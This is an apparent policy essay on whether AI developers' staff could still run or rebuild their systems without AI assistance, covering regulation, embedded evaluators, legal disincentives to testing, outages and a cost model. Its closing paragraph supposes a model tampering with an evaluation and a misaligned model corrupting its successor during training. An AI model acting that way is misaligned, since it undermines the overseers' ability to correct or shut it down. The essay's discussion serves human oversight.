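Companies that sign the code must assess the risk of losing control, which the code defines as humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A regulator could argue that this covers a company too dependent on a model to switch it off, but the company could reply that the off switch works. The code also requires companies to give the people who manage risk enough staff, money, computing power and knowledge. A company must review its safety framework every year, or sooner if a change in how it develops models could make the risks unacceptable. Handing a component over to AI agents might be such a change. None of these provisions requires a company to check whether people could take the component back.

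The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the risks from using the company's models internally, but not staff ability. If a developer included an annual reconstitution test in its framework, however, the law would require it to run the test. If it later shrank the test, it would have to publish and justify the change within 30 days, which would leave a public record of the reduction.

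A cautious developer would therefore leave the test out of the framework or promise only "regular continuity exercises", which a tabletop discussion would satisfy. The law also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban might deter a developer from testing four components and then announcing that its staff could manage all twelve.

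In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups California's law, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation. According to the same document, California and New York already require developers to test their models and publish a summary of the results, a safety framework and system cards. A duty to disclose would affect a reconstitution test only after a company had decided to run one.

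The US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Government testers would see a nearly finished model but learn little about the people who built it. Amodei wanted the order to go further and require tests for four kinds of risk, including automated research and development, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A test for automated research and development measures how much research an AI can do, not how much people could do without it.

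Professional standards have the same gap. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but that its auditors check whether management processes exist, not what staff understand. US bank supervisors have detailed guidance on managing the risks of financial models, but the 2026 revision excludes generative AI and AI agents. Regulators do certify people's knowledge in some industries, such as nuclear power and drug manufacturing.

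### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work at the companies could reach staff more easily than any of these laws could. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their job is to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. By October six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

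*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably to Amodei's wider proposal. In its policy blueprint, OpenAI calls for a stronger federal centre that would evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement, according to a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

None of these commitments mentions what staff can do without AI, but the evaluators' role could easily include checking it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators can speak directly to employees and look for blind spots. An evaluator who already knows the company could approve the list of components, draw the ones to be tested and choose the week of the test. The company would still have to let evaluators order a test, which is a greater power than watching one.

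Money should not be the obstacle. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, or at least $200 million a year on average. A scaled-down run and a week of full-scale training would together cost $26 million, which is 13% of $200 million.

Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. The company also keeps the right to require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. If an evaluator changed the No-AI rule for reconstitution tests every year, they could not tell whether the staff had got worse or the test had got harder.

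Evaluators also lack the power to punish. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. If METR's staff saw a company shrinking a test, they could publish a warning, but the company could continue.

The legislation Amodei outlined in November would supply some of that force. It has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. In the passages Lifland quotes, every frontier developer would have to admit evaluators and complete a risk assessment each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

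Amodei's worst case for recursive self-improvement is a chain of models that build their successors "without any human intervention and understanding". A reconstitution test would help measure how close a company is to that point, but the principles do not include one. It would help to extend the first principle slightly, so that each risk assessment lists when staff last ran or rebuilt each component without AI.

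A company could pick an evaluator who sets easy tasks. The framework Anthropic proposed in June would counter this with a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, according to The Decoder. It would also impose civil penalties for false statements.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

More scrutiny does not always produce more honest tests. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Meanwhile, Anthropic was going public. Karpf described it in September as preparing to list, and its shares were trading by the end of November.

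No developer is known to have avoided or staged a reconstitution test for legal reasons, so the effect of this pressure is an inference. If a report showed that staff had failed to rebuild three of four components, a regulator could demand it, a plaintiff could quote it in court and investors could sell because of it. A company can avoid having such a report by never running the test, or by coaching its staff through an easy one and producing a report it would willingly hand over.

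A Google case makes the inference more plausible. In 2018 the company found a software bug that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, and staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Google did not disclose the bug for months, during which its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. Investors sued, an appeals court allowed the case to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Lawyers at other companies might conclude from this that they should disclose failures quickly, or that staff should avoid putting such warnings in writing.

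Scrutiny can also affect how a company words a result. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator.

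The two versions are consistent, and the public one was arguably the company's best guess, but it left out an important doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The published report of a reconstitution test could similarly omit qualifications that were in the engineers' report.

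Staging a test also carries legal risks. Suppose a company passed a staged test and told investors that its staff could work without AI, and then a shutdown halted its research for a month. Lawyers would find the preparation pack and learn that the company had hand-picked the team, and the pass would look like deception. A careful legal department would probably worry more about this than about having no test. Legal risk therefore seems more likely to make companies run fewer tests and write less down about them than to make them advertise many staged ones.

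### Making failure safer to report

One remedy is confidential reporting. California already requires large developers to regularly send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, and it exempts these summaries from public records requests. A developer could file its reconstitution results the same way, including the sensitive list of components its staff could not rebuild.

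The public would then have to trust the agency to notice if large-scale training had disappeared from the list since the previous year. A compromise would be to publish what each test covered and keep confidential whether the staff passed. Anyone could then see the notice period, the components, the scale and the No-AI rule, which is most of what they would need to detect drift. A confidential filing also might not protect the company's own copy from a subpoena.

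Another remedy is to protect companies that report their failures honestly. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is already "not an admission of wrongdoing". US aviation goes further, in that a pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days to a scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, although the violation may still go on their record. A similar rule for AI developers could bar regulators from fining a company for failing a reconstitution test if it reported the failure in full.

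Such a promise would remove some of the pressure to improve. A company could fail on the same grader every year, report it faithfully and never train anyone to rebuild it. The protection should therefore expire if the company has not fixed the weakness by an agreed date.

A wider shield, covering the harm as well as the failed test, would be worse for other people. Someone harmed because a developer could not switch off a faulty model would want to use the failed test as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and strongly agrees with, Amodei argues that compliance with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. Lawmakers could follow that principle by protecting only the failed test. But the company's lawyers would know that the report could still be used in court after an accident, so this narrower protection might not make the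 company much more willing to run a test.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

According to the Lawfare analysis, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it. Mythos had been available since April, but only to selected organisations.

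It is unclear whether Anthropic's own staff also lost access to the models. If they kept it, the episode tested how the company handled its customers and the government, but provided no evidence about how staff work without the models. A partial loss is also possible in principle, because US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. An order of this kind could bar some engineers from using a model that their colleagues could still use. A drill is unlikely to include that situation unless someone thinks of it beforehand.

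Anthropic's published figures are too coarse to settle the matter. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024, up from 5.8 times in the first. The withdrawal covered 19 of the quarter's 91 days. If output had fallen back to 5.8 times the 2021–2024 level on those days, an average of 8.6 times on the other 72 would still have produced the reported figure. Weekly figures, which the company presumably has, could reveal a drop of that size.

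Even if the staff did lose both models, they would still have had Anthropic's older ones. If the new models made a researcher 2.5 times as productive as working unaided, and the older ones 2.3 times, the researcher would lose 19 × (1 − 2.3/2.5), or about a day and a half of output, over 19 days. Without any AI, the loss would be more than 11 days. A company could therefore come through such a withdrawal easily without learning how its staff would manage without any AI.

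### Outages as unplanned tests

Outages are usually shorter, but they can disable everything at once. On 11 December 2024 OpenAI's services failed or ran badly for more than four hours. According to the company's account, its engineers had installed a new monitoring service that overloaded the software managing its computing clusters. They had tried it on a smaller cluster first, but the fault appeared only on large ones. They found the cause within minutes, but removing the service was much harder because they needed the overloaded software to do it.

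The fault depended on scale and disabled the tool needed for the repair, two problems that a reconstitution test could easily miss. In 2024 the engineers probably did most of the repair by hand. If a similar fault in 2026 also cut off the agents that staff use to diagnose problems, the company would learn within hours whether anyone could still repair its clusters without them.

Substitutes can fail at the same time as the original. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries internet traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. Affected users who had planned to switch from one to the other could not. Staff at the developers may have had internal routes to their own models.

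Real interruptions have advantages that test organisers find hard to reproduce. Staff get no notice, nobody picks the team, and managers cannot end the interruption when it becomes expensive. It may also affect every component at once, while a series of drills may withdraw AI from only one component at a time.

But a four-hour outage tests very little. Someone whom AI makes 2.5 times as productive loses about 2.4 hours of their usual output, and can make up some of it by moving the next day's meeting into the outage. Nobody starts rebuilding a data filter by hand when the model will probably be back by evening. Even the engineers who repair the service exercise only one or two of the twelve components.

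A developer could learn more from an outage by extending it for a few people. When the service returned, an evaluator could draw ten names and ask those staff to work without AI for two more weeks. The company would not have chosen the date, and the participants would have had no time to prepare instructions. At the very least, the company could record who got stuck, on what, and which substitute they used.

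Software teams outside the AI companies have begun to ask similar questions. In *The continuity test is for your tool stack too*, Ottosen (2026) asks "Could you go on without Cursor?", referring to a popular AI coding tool, and suggests that teams plan a drill called a "Disaster Party". The short note was written during the June withdrawal but does not mention it.

### When a developer would want the answer

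Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Even without an outside requirement, a developer in that position would want to know how much its staff could still do if the assistance stopped.

Whether a test is worth its cost depends on five quantities. Let p be the yearly chance of losing AI for long enough to matter, q the chance that the test finds a weakness the company can fix, and L the loss that fixing it would prevent. Let C be the cost of the test, and R the expected legal and financial cost of having a failure on record. The test pays for itself within a year if

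p × q × L > C + q × R.

With q at 50% and C at $26 million (a scaled-down run plus a week at full scale), the calculation still needs the cost of a stoppage. Anthropic's research compute plausibly costs $4.1 billion to $16.4 billion a year, or about $11 million to $45 million a day, so a weakness that left it idle for 30 days would waste roughly $340 million to $1.35 billion. The table gives the lowest yearly chance of losing AI at which the test would be worthwhile.

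| | Stoppage costs $340m | Stoppage costs $1.35bn |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded failure costs nothing | 15% | 4% |
| A recorded failure costs $50m | 30% | 8% |

In this example, fear of a recorded failure doubles the level of risk at which a company would choose to test. Protection for honest failures could therefore matter as much as cheaper computing. The estimates of L are rough. A company could reduce the loss by putting idle chips to other uses, but falling behind its rivals would add to it.

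Nobody knows p, the yearly chance of a long and total loss of AI, but it is probably well below 15%, because the June withdrawal was one event at one company and removed only two models. The larger test is hard to justify on self-interest alone unless a stoppage would be very expensive.

Small drills are much easier to justify. Rebuilding one grader takes about 240 staff hours, or $72,000 at $300 an hour. If the drill has a 50% chance of exposing a weakness that would leave compute idle for a day, it pays for itself once p exceeds about 1.3%. A developer that refuses even this either considers the danger remote or worries more about the record than the cost.

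If a developer had reason to distrust its current model, p would rise far above the figures in the table. A developer that caught its model tampering with an evaluation, for example, would have to seriously consider switching it off within weeks. If a misaligned model corrupted its successor because nobody could rebuild the training process without it, much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. The developer's own value for L would be too small, so it would run fewer tests than everyone else would want. This is the strongest reason for a legal requirement.
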